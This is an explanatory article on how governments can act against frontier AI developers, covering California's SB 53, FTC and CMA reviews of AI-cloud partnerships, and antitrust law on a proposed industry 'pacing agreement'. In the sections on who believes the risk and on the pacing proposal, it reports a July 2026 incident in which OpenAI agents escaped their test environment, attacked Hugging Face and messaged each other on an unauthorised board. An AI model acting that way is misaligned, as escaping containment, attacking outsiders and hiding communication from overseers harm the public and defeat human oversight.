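# Government responses to catastrophic-risk AI: antitrust, regulation and the security state

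## What governments can do about a dangerous AI developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial-intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. The heads of several of these companies say that their technology could one day kill a great many people or escape human control. These warnings raise the question of what a state may lawfully do about such a company.

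Most of the available powers come from older laws written to deal with cartels, false advertising, arms exports and wartime production. Officials have used some of these powers on AI developers, often for reasons that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

### Catastrophe and extinction

An extinction-level risk could kill all or nearly all people. Catastrophic risk is a wider term that also covers smaller disasters with mass casualties. On 27 September 2026, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told NBC that AI was powerful enough to drive events that "cause a billion deaths" (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). A disaster of that size would be catastrophic but not extinction-level, because most people would survive.

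Legal definitions start far lower. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI laws, gives the wording. A catastrophic risk under the Act is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms:

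- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human supervision, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Lawful activity of the federal government falls outside the definition altogether, however many people it kills.

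Fifty people is roughly one 160-millionth of the world's population, but the Act sets no separate duty for risks of human extinction. A developer that thinks its model might cause extinction must file the same paperwork with California as one that thinks its model might cause a severe industrial accident.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later modifications. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A fixed count of operations is easy to check but becomes outdated as AI advances. From 2027, a state department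 must review the definitions every year.

### Who believes it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps on their own) could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He was extrapolating from a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That much damage would be hundreds of times California's threshold and far short of extinction, but Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing unless safeguards improve too.

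Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of the field, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, a figure that the progressive news site Common Dreams repeated after the American midterm elections of November 2026. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the AI companies' project to Russian roulette in the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (4 December 2026). Both men know the technology well, but these are still judgments, and there is no record of comparable cases against which to check a figure like 10–20%.

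David Sacks, who advises the White House on technology, told CBS News in September that fears about AI were overblown and the risks manageable, according to Asianet Newsable's *White House says AI fears 'overblown', puts onus on tech companies*. But a person can reject estimates of extinction risk and still want the government to intervene. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose title refers to the slang term for a person's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, finds little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition. It also argues that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, and that governments must account for the real risks. Its writers have spent their careers arguing against environmental apocalypse and claim no special knowledge of AI.

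Flat denial is rarer, but the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein said in the Common Dreams article, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming". (Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field.) She was worried about the people who would control the software.

Each camp suspects the other's motives. Sacks told the developers to stop pretending that their wish to slow down was purely altruistic, and Breakthrough Journal mentions the theory that they want relief from the enormous sums they have spent on the race. Amodei acknowledges that critics have long accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking rules that favor it. These suspicions are a good reason to treat the developers as parties to the dispute rather than neutral experts, but they don't show whether the risk is real.

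President Donald Trump's position is less clear. In September he told a reporter "It's going to be fine" and said there would always be something to stop the machines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’* (2026). An unnamed industry source told the paper that his advisers were divided, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the most worried and most of the administration in favour of going faster. Trump's reassurance assumes that the government has a way to stop a dangerous system, which depends on the law.

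### From talks to ownership

The mildest thing a government can do is talk to the companies and collect promises, which takes no legal power. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. According to the Associated Press, it consisted largely of voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors to assess safety. A company that breaks such a promise may embarrass itself, but a court would not enforce the promise.

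Testing goes a step further, because officials examine the model itself. In the United States it is also voluntary. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 rests on the president's authority to direct federal agencies. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that under the order the National Security Agency, the signals-intelligence service, decides when a system counts as a "covered frontier model" and sets up a channel through which developers can submit such systems for review before release, though they may decline. Britain has the same problem. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) praises the country's AI Security Institute but notes that it is not a regulator. Cooperation does not guarantee the institute access to new models before release, or that any action will follow when its assessment of a model's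 safety differs from the company's.

The first compulsory step is an investigation. Under statutes such as the Federal Trade Commission Act, a US agency can issue a civil investigative demand, which requires a company to provide documents or testimony before any lawsuit. The company does not have to change its models while it responds.

Legislatures can impose binding rules through ordinary legislation, as California did with SB 53. The Act requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An analysis for the California Legislature gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, which is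 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that could incur it. The larger limitation is that each developer writes its own plan. California can punish a company for departing from its plan, but the Act sets no limit on how much risk the plan may accept.

Members of Congress have introduced bills that would go further. The most drastic, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban the development of superintelligence. Such bills would need Republican votes to pass. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic seats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. If every Democrat votes in favour, a bill would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so it would need 11 Republican senators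 and as many as 40 Republican representatives. The White House's own legislative proposal would instead pre-empt state AI laws, a category that includes SB 53, and create no new regulatory bodies, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

Unlike a general rule, an order against a product names a company or a model. Several unrelated statutes permit such orders. The Federal Trade Commission can order a company to stop an unlawful practice. Export-control law lets the government forbid the transfer of software or technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals without a licence. Procurement law permits a supply-chain-risk designation, which bars or limits a supplier's products in government systems on security grounds. But American law seems to lack a plain power to halt a model because it is too dangerous. On 30 November 2026 Amodei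 urged Congress to create one, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, which suggests that no American official already holds it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of such a power among ten gaps in British law.

Governments can order a company to produce as well as to stop. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president direct private industry for national defence, for instance by requiring a company to put government contracts ahead of its other customers. The most extreme option is nationalisation, the transfer of a company or its assets to state ownership. In the United States, this requires authority from Congress, and the Fifth Amendment obliges the government to pay just compensation. Congress did something close to this with nuclear technology in 1946. In "soft nationalisation", the state directs a company without owning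 it.

This list is ordered by how much control the state takes, which is a poor guide to how much safety it gets. If a president invoked the Defense Production Act, one of the strongest tools on the list, to obtain more powerful models for the military, that would speed up what Hinton and Russell fear.

### Three grounds, and the agencies that go with them

An American agency can act against a company only on a ground that its statutes recognise, and danger alone is not one. The ground determines which agency can act and what it can order.

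The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also protects consumers, enforce antitrust law, the law against agreements and conduct that restrict competition. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. The two agencies can challenge mergers, seek to break up companies and attack agreements between rivals, some of which are illegal whatever their purpose. Antitrust law gives them no power to make a model safer. It may even prevent developers from agreeing to slow down, because they would be competitors agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Sacks thinks the companies are asking for permission to form a cartel.

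The FTC is the only federal agency among these bodies that acts on harm to consumers or the public, which it does through its authority over unfair or deceptive practices. It confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but has not said whether it has found any violation. Keith contrasts this investigation with the FTC's 2024 inquiry into partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers, which was about competition. Consumer law is much better suited to scams and data leaks than to the risk of human extinction. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. An official would struggle to meet that test in court with a disputed forecast of extinction.

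The Commerce Department and the Pentagon get involved when the harm is to national security. Commerce promotes American business and administers export controls on most civilian technology. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models but cannot license or ban them. The Pentagon (the Defense Department) runs the armed forces and buys what they use, so its power over developers comes mostly from contracts. The June order gave the job of deciding which models should be reviewed to the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon and therefore of the security state (a government's military, intelligence and national-security bodies).

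The executive can move fastest on national security grounds, which need not involve danger to the public. Klare recounts that in contract talks in February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude to govern autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of US citizens. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI, and he declared the company a supply-chain risk over these restrictions.

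### The modern cases

- 2024: The FTC opens a competition inquiry into partnerships between AI developers and large cloud providers.
- August 2025: The European Union's first duties for developers of general-purpose AI models take effect.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- February 2026: Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- 2 June 2026: Trump orders a system of voluntary government review before release.
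- June 2026: The US government issues an export-control order against two Claude models.
- September 2026: Amodei proposes that developers slow down together, with government help.
- September 2026: Six technology companies sign a voluntary accord with Trump.
- 30 September 2026: The FTC confirms its investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others.
- 18 November 2026: A House of Commons committee calls for statutory powers over frontier AI in Britain.

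## Competition reviews of partnerships between AI developers and large technology firms

Competition authorities began examining frontier AI developers in late 2023 because they were worried about market power. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials in Washington, London and Brussels investigated how much control these investments gave the three companies, but not whether the models were dangerous.

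### How the deals work

A developer needs enormous computing power to train a model and still more to run it for customers. It usually rents that power from a cloud company, which owns the data centres. In these partnerships the cloud company is also an investor. It puts money into the developer, and the developer promises to spend a large part of it on the investor's computing services. FTC staff call this "circular spending" in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which gives these publicly reported figures:

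| Partnership | Investment | Developer's cloud commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any commitment tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic thus promised Google more than Google had invested. The investor also risks less than the headline sum. One cloud company noted in its internal documents that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. Another document listed a large cloud commitment as the first reason for a partnership.

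### What the FTC found

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to answer questions about their three partnerships. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand written reports for studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose. *Order to File a Special Report* (2024) gave each company 45 days to respond. The FTC wanted the contracts, the reasons behind them, and evidence of the investors' influence over matters such as product launches, prices and hiring.

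Staff published their findings a year later but blacked out or anonymised much of the evidence to protect business secrets. They often state that "at least one" partnership has a certain term without saying which.

The technology firms had modest formal control rights over the AI developers. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board for some months, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. At least one cloud company had a right to be consulted, and at least one was entitled to advance notice of important decisions.

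Exclusivity terms made developers more dependent on their investors. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the investor's cloud. Changing suppliers would be slow even without such terms, because developers write software for particular chips and some of those chips are available only from Amazon or Google. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud, and it seems to have still been moving 17 months later.

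The investors also learned a great deal about partners they competed with, since all three build their own AI models. At least one received its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Some partners exchanged employees, whom one company described as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

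Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in an agency statement that such partnerships can create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key inputs and expose sensitive information. The FTC's staff drew no conclusion about the effect on competition, because they had studied five companies and had not gathered evidence from rivals. They found that in 2023 one cloud company could not meet demand from a growing number of start-ups for short bursts of computing power. But chips were scarce everywhere that year, and the staff could not say how much of the shortage came from the partnerships.

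Two Republican commissioners voted to publish the report but objected to its section on possible future harms. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, advised readers to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He wanted the FTC to stop large technology companies from blunting a competitive threat by controlling AI developers. Ferguson, whom President Trump made chairman three days later, also warned that hasty regulation could strangle the technology or drive it to hostile foreign states.

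### The British test of material influence

British merger law catches much more than takeovers. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the national competition regulator, recognises three levels of control over a company:

- An investor with *material influence* can sway the company's policy, for example through a veto or because the company depends on its supplies.
- An investor with *de facto control* can decide that policy in practice.
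- An investor with a *controlling interest* has control in law.

Reaching any of these levels, or moving up from one to the next, can count as a merger. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains that "policy" here means a company's behaviour in the marketplace, including its strategic direction.

When one business gains influence over another, the CMA has jurisdiction only if the target's British turnover exceeds a threshold or the two businesses together supply more than 25% of some product or service. If the deal has already gone through, the CMA generally has four months to act. It decides whether a deal harms competition only if it has jurisdiction, and most of the AI partnerships never reached that stage.

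The CMA opened its investigation into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, after a crisis at OpenAI. On 17 November the board of the non-profit that governs OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice. It then hired Altman and offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. On 21 November OpenAI announced his return and a largely new board.

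The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether Microsoft now controlled OpenAI. Microsoft conceded that it had held material influence over OpenAI since its first investment in 2019. The CMA had not reviewed that deal because OpenAI was not yet selling anything in Britain, and by the time of the crisis at OpenAI it was far too late to do so. The CMA could intervene only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

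In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had not gained de facto control of OpenAI. The evidence was mixed. As OpenAI's supplier, Microsoft could put significant pressure on it, and OpenAI's planned collaboration with one of Microsoft's competitors did not go ahead after OpenAI discussed it with Microsoft. But OpenAI had also struck a deal with Apple and raised money from other investors. In January 2025 Microsoft loosened its exclusive rights, which allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI, as it had all along.

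The relationship changed while the CMA was examining it. Microsoft gained its observer seat in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. Scrutiny may have encouraged these concessions, though the CMA linked the January changes to OpenAI's growing need for computing power.

TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics suspected political pressure because the government was pressing regulators to promote growth and the decision came a day after the inquiry formally launched. The timing is weak evidence, since Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025) counts about 14 months of scrutiny before the decision, so the launch was a formality. Political pressure is harder to rule out because the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) admits there is no bright line between material influence and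 control, and it removed many of the crucial details from the published text. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, cautioned that the decision was about jurisdiction and did not give the partnership a clean bill of health, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*.

**Amazon, Google and Anthropic.** Amazon had the right to advise Anthropic on significant business issues and could expect early notice of any change of control so that it could make a counteroffer, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*. The CMA never decided whether this amounted to material influence. The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic* quotes its reason, that the deal met neither the turnover test nor the share-of-supply test. In November 2024 the CMA found that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify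 for investigation either.

These tests measure sales in Britain, which makes sense for protecting British customers. But they are a poor guide to danger, because a developer could train one of the most capable models in the world while selling very little in Britain.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost the whole team of Inflection, a small developer with a chatbot called Pi, and licensed its technology, but did not buy the company. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* still treats the deal as a merger, because the team's know-how was the core of the business and Microsoft could carry on Inflection's plans. The CMA said that acquiring a team might count as a merger even without any other assets.

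The share-of-supply test was easy to meet. Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, so the CMA counted ChatGPT as one of Microsoft's products, which put the combined share of British visits to chatbot websites above 25%. This gave the CMA jurisdiction over the purchase of a weak competitor, although it had none over Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the strongest one. The CMA cleared the deal on its merits because Pi had very few users and rivals did not regard its emotional intelligence as a serious threat.

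### The European Commission, and what followed

The European Commission said in January 2024 that it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI under EU merger law. That law applies only when one company gains lasting control of another, which is a higher bar than material influence. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said that Microsoft had not acquired such control. She said the Commission would instead ask about the exclusivity clauses in the companies' agreement, which it can examine under the rules on restrictive agreements.

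The Commission regarded the Inflection deal as a merger, but the deal was too small to qualify automatically for EU review. Seven member states asked the Commission to take the case, then withdrew their requests in September 2024 after the EU's highest court ruled that national authorities cannot refer deals they have no power to review themselves.

In America, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs wrote in *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement* that it expected closer scrutiny from the new administration. That was a reasonable reading of Ferguson's statement. Yet in July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC investigations begun under President Biden, to ensure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. According to Keith, the investigation of AI companies that the FTC confirmed in September 2026 concerns risks to consumers, not competition.

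Meanwhile, the deals grew. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia announced that they would invest up to $5 billion and up to $10 billion, respectively, in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. The deal made Anthropic less dependent on Amazon and Google but gave Microsoft a stake in OpenAI's closest rival.

### Did safety count?

None of these authorities gave the danger of AI as a reason to intervene or to hold back. The CMA was concerned that Microsoft might cut off rivals' access to OpenAI's models and that competition might weaken in chatbots and cloud computing. Ferguson came closest to a security argument when he mentioned hostile states, but he did so to argue for restraint in regulating AI generally.

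Safety came up once in OpenAI's evidence to the CMA, when the company said that it alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products. OpenAI offered this as proof of its independence from Microsoft. Whether it was spending enough on safety had no bearing on the legal question.

The omission matters most in the case of Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to be able to overrule the business to protect its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. The CMA found that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, and used this finding to assess Microsoft's control over OpenAI's commercial policy. No competition authority was responsible for assessing what the episode meant for a board that might one day need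 to stop a dangerous project.

### Concentration against competition

One side of the dispute thinks concentration weakens oversight. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in *Confronting Tech Power* (2023) that control over data and computing gives a few companies power that governments must confront directly. The partnerships raise a more specific concern about whether a developer can stop its own project. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, his company had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue the work. If he was right, OpenAI's board could have shut the company down without stopping the project.

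But Altman's return is weaker evidence for this view than it appears. The CMA called Microsoft an influential actor rather than the driver of events, because OpenAI's executives and staff applied much of the pressure. Any rich rival could have offered them jobs, so their threat to leave would have been just as credible with more such rivals.

Others think more competitors make an AI race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, sets out a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain level of skill and chooses how much care to take, and care slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful it was. Adding teams can raise the danger because each has more reason to take less care. The effect is strongest when speed depends more on taking risks than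 on skill.

The model assumes that one team wins everything and that safety always slows development. A developer whose customers will pay for reliability may have reasons to be careful that the model leaves out. Still, the FTC's documents show that one cloud company felt pressure to move quickly. It feared that if it waited for its own models to mature, it would miss the chance to develop essential technology.

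It is also unclear whether the people who should have wanted the authorities to block these partnerships were those worried about the largest firms' power or those worried about an AI race. An Amazon spokesperson defended the company's investment in Anthropic as a spur to "entry and competition in generative AI". If that is true, the deals added a well-funded competitor, and people worried about racing had a reason to oppose them. The two groups disagree most sharply about access to computing. Forcing cloud companies to serve every developer on equal terms would reduce the largest firms' power but help more developers reach the frontier. Both groups can more easily accept limits on an investor's control rights, which could protect a developer's independence without adding a competitor.

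OpenAI also raises the worry about racing in its charter. It promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start helping it, if that rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Antitrust authorities are usually suspicious when one competitor agrees to make way for another.

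## The 2026 proposal to slow down together, and antitrust law

OpenAI's charter deals with one company making way for one rival. In 2026 several frontier developers discussed a broader arrangement, called a pacing agreement, in which competitors would slow or pause development under stated conditions. Its supporters think it could prevent a catastrophe, but in law it looks a lot like a cartel.

### How the proposal came about

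A developer that slows down alone gives up its lead without slowing anyone else. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extinction-level risks from technology, called on all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no developer paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to mistrust, because no developer could be confident that the others would pause too.

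Anthropic returned to the idea in June 2026, in an essay about AI systems that design their own successors. The company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought a pause would mean little unless well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions and checked that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

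In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, stresses that he wants development to slow, not halt. His two main reasons for acting now were that AI systems had begun to speed up the creation of better AI systems and that safety research was falling behind. He also pointed to July's attack on Hugging Face, in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment. Hundreds of them attacked the platform, and they exchanged more than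 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer admits independent evaluators from organisations such as METR, which measures what AI models can do. The evaluators get continuing access, much like an employee's, to the company's systems, training and safety practices.
2. Developers coordinate the pace of progress across the industry.
3. Countries cooperate on the problem worldwide.

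Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its rivals, according to the news agency ANI. Altman of OpenAI, Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's proposals the same day. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). His only concrete promise was that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, which a company can do by itself. He named no speed limit, date or level of danger at which OpenAI would slow down.

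Because of antitrust law, Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them, and thought it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but did not think the companies needed to wait for an exemption. A waiver for conversations would let the companies discuss a slowdown, but they would need further legal protection before they could safely agree on one.

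### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to prove an agreement. A company that decides on its own to produce less does not violate section 1, even if its rivals later make the same choice.

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Under the per se rule, a few kinds of agreement between rivals are illegal whatever their purpose or effects, mainly agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court justified the per se rule by the very high probability that such agreements harm competition. The case concerned limits on televised college football. The Court applied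 the rule of reason because teams cannot run a league without agreeing on some rules, but it still found the limits illegal.

A joint pause is, on its face, an agreement to limit output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that courts sometimes hesitate to apply the per se rule to an unfamiliar arrangement, and a pause that begins when a model fails a safety test would be one. But a court's unfamiliarity with an industry does not by itself prevent it from applying the rule. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the Supreme Court applied it to doctors who had agreed on maximum fees, although judges had little antitrust experience with health care.

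The choice of test could decide the case. Under the per se rule, developers could not defend a pause with evidence that their models were dangerous, so even a judge who believed that a model could help kill a million people might have to rule against them. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can also sue.

The rule of reason might not protect the developers either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided when it passed the Act that competition produces better results, and the Court would not let an industry decide otherwise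 for itself.

The most natural defence of a pause, that competition makes AI too dangerous, is the weakest one in court because it repeats the engineers' argument. Developers would do better to argue that the pause helps competition, perhaps because customers will buy more from an industry whose models they can trust, even though the purpose of the pause is to keep people alive.

Felstead, an antitrust researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different in kind because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. Of these two features, only the scale of the danger separates AI from engineering, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer. Developers could also argue that their restraint is narrower. The engineers banned competitive bidding on every project, safe or not, whereas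 a well-designed pause would apply only to models with a specific dangerous capability and would end once the developers had dealt with it. Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable to such a pause, but companies could not rely on that.

### One dangerous model and four kinds of pause

*Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, is the most developed proposal for a joint pause. It has several versions, and Felstead has worked out how American antitrust law would probably treat each.

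Suppose the three leading developers are called Ash, Birch and Cedar. Evaluators test Ash's new model and find that it can break into hospital networks without human help. Ash stops training the model and similar ones, and publishes no related research. Birch and Cedar hear of the result and do the same. Researchers then study the dangerous capability and add safeguards. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds.

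The legal position depends on why Birch and Cedar stop. If each decides by itself, because it fears an accident or public anger, there is no agreement, so Section 1 does not apply and a court does not have to choose between the two tests. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint about rivals' similar behaviour must also give grounds for thinking that they agreed on it. This kind of pause is the safest legally, but it is also the easiest to abandon. Birch knows that Cedar can start training again the next day.

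Public statements make it harder to tell whether companies decided independently. If Birch announces that it will stop when Cedar does, and Cedar announces that it accepts, a court might find an agreement even though neither company signed anything. Anthropic's statement in June was conditional on what its rivals did, and it left open what would happen if one of them accepted.

Ash, Birch and Cedar could instead sign separate contracts with the same outside auditor, who tests all their frontier models. Each promises to pause certain work if the auditor reports that its own model or a rival's has failed. None of these contracts is between competitors. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor with objective tests would give the developers a plausible case for the rule of reason. But Birch would still be cutting its output because of a failure at Ash, much as it would under a direct agreement.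 Courts can find a conspiracy among competitors even when each has signed only with a third party. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers, although Apple had a separate contract with each of them.

The developers could reduce the antitrust risk by dropping their promises about rivals' models. Birch would then pause only in response to its own test results, and it might continue with a model as dangerous as Ash's if its tests had missed the problem. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators is closer to this arrangement than to a joint pause. Its main antitrust risk is that evaluators who work inside several competitors could pass commercial secrets from one company to another.

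In a pausing agreement, Ash, Birch and Cedar contract directly with one another, hire a third party to run the tests, and promise to report failures and pause until their models meet the thresholds. This is an agreement between competitors to limit what they develop and sell, and Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would apply the per se rule. Written terms, inspections and penalties help such a pause work because they give each company more reason to trust the others' promises, but they also make it easier to challenge in court because they are evidence of an agreement.

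Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a specified danger threshold. Ash, Birch and Cedar would then be obeying the law rather than conspiring, so neither antitrust test would apply. A statute could also bind a fourth developer that would never have signed an agreement. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but sees no sign that one is imminent. Even with a statute, a developer in another country might carry on.

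The same analysis applies to OpenAI's charter. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing with a safer rival. Helping that rival would presumably require the rival's consent, and Felstead thinks the resulting deal might be an unlawful agreement to restrict output. The question may never arise, since the charter does not define which rivals are safe enough or how close they must be to success.

### Possible shelters

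The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects some joint research. When Congress passed the original version in 1984, its supporters argued that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology. Under the Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to companies' conduct in carrying out a contract for a joint research venture. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC, they can also limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses, and they may recover their legal fees if they win. Ash and Birch could probably use the Act to develop tests together and compare results.

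The Act does not cover agreements that restrict how the participants market, distribute or provide their products. This is a serious problem for a pause, because it would delay the release of new models. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that Congress add an exception for limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk, provided that the process is transparent, temporary and open to review. Holland & Knight describes the Act's current protection as only partial.

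A joint standards body would face a similar limit. AI executives have long discussed common safety standards, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that organises safety research and information sharing. A 2004 amendment to the Act extends the rule of reason to organisations that develop standards, but its definition of such an organisation excludes the companies that take part. Developers could probably agree on a way to measure a model's hacking ability, but if they also agreed not to release any model above a certain score, they would again be limiting output.

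Developers can also ask the Justice Department about a plan before they carry it out. In a business-review letter, the department can reply that it does not currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even after a favourable letter, the department could change its mind and private plaintiffs could sue. Felstead suspects that developers have avoided the procedure because a refusal to answer would leave them more uncertain and more worried about an investigation.

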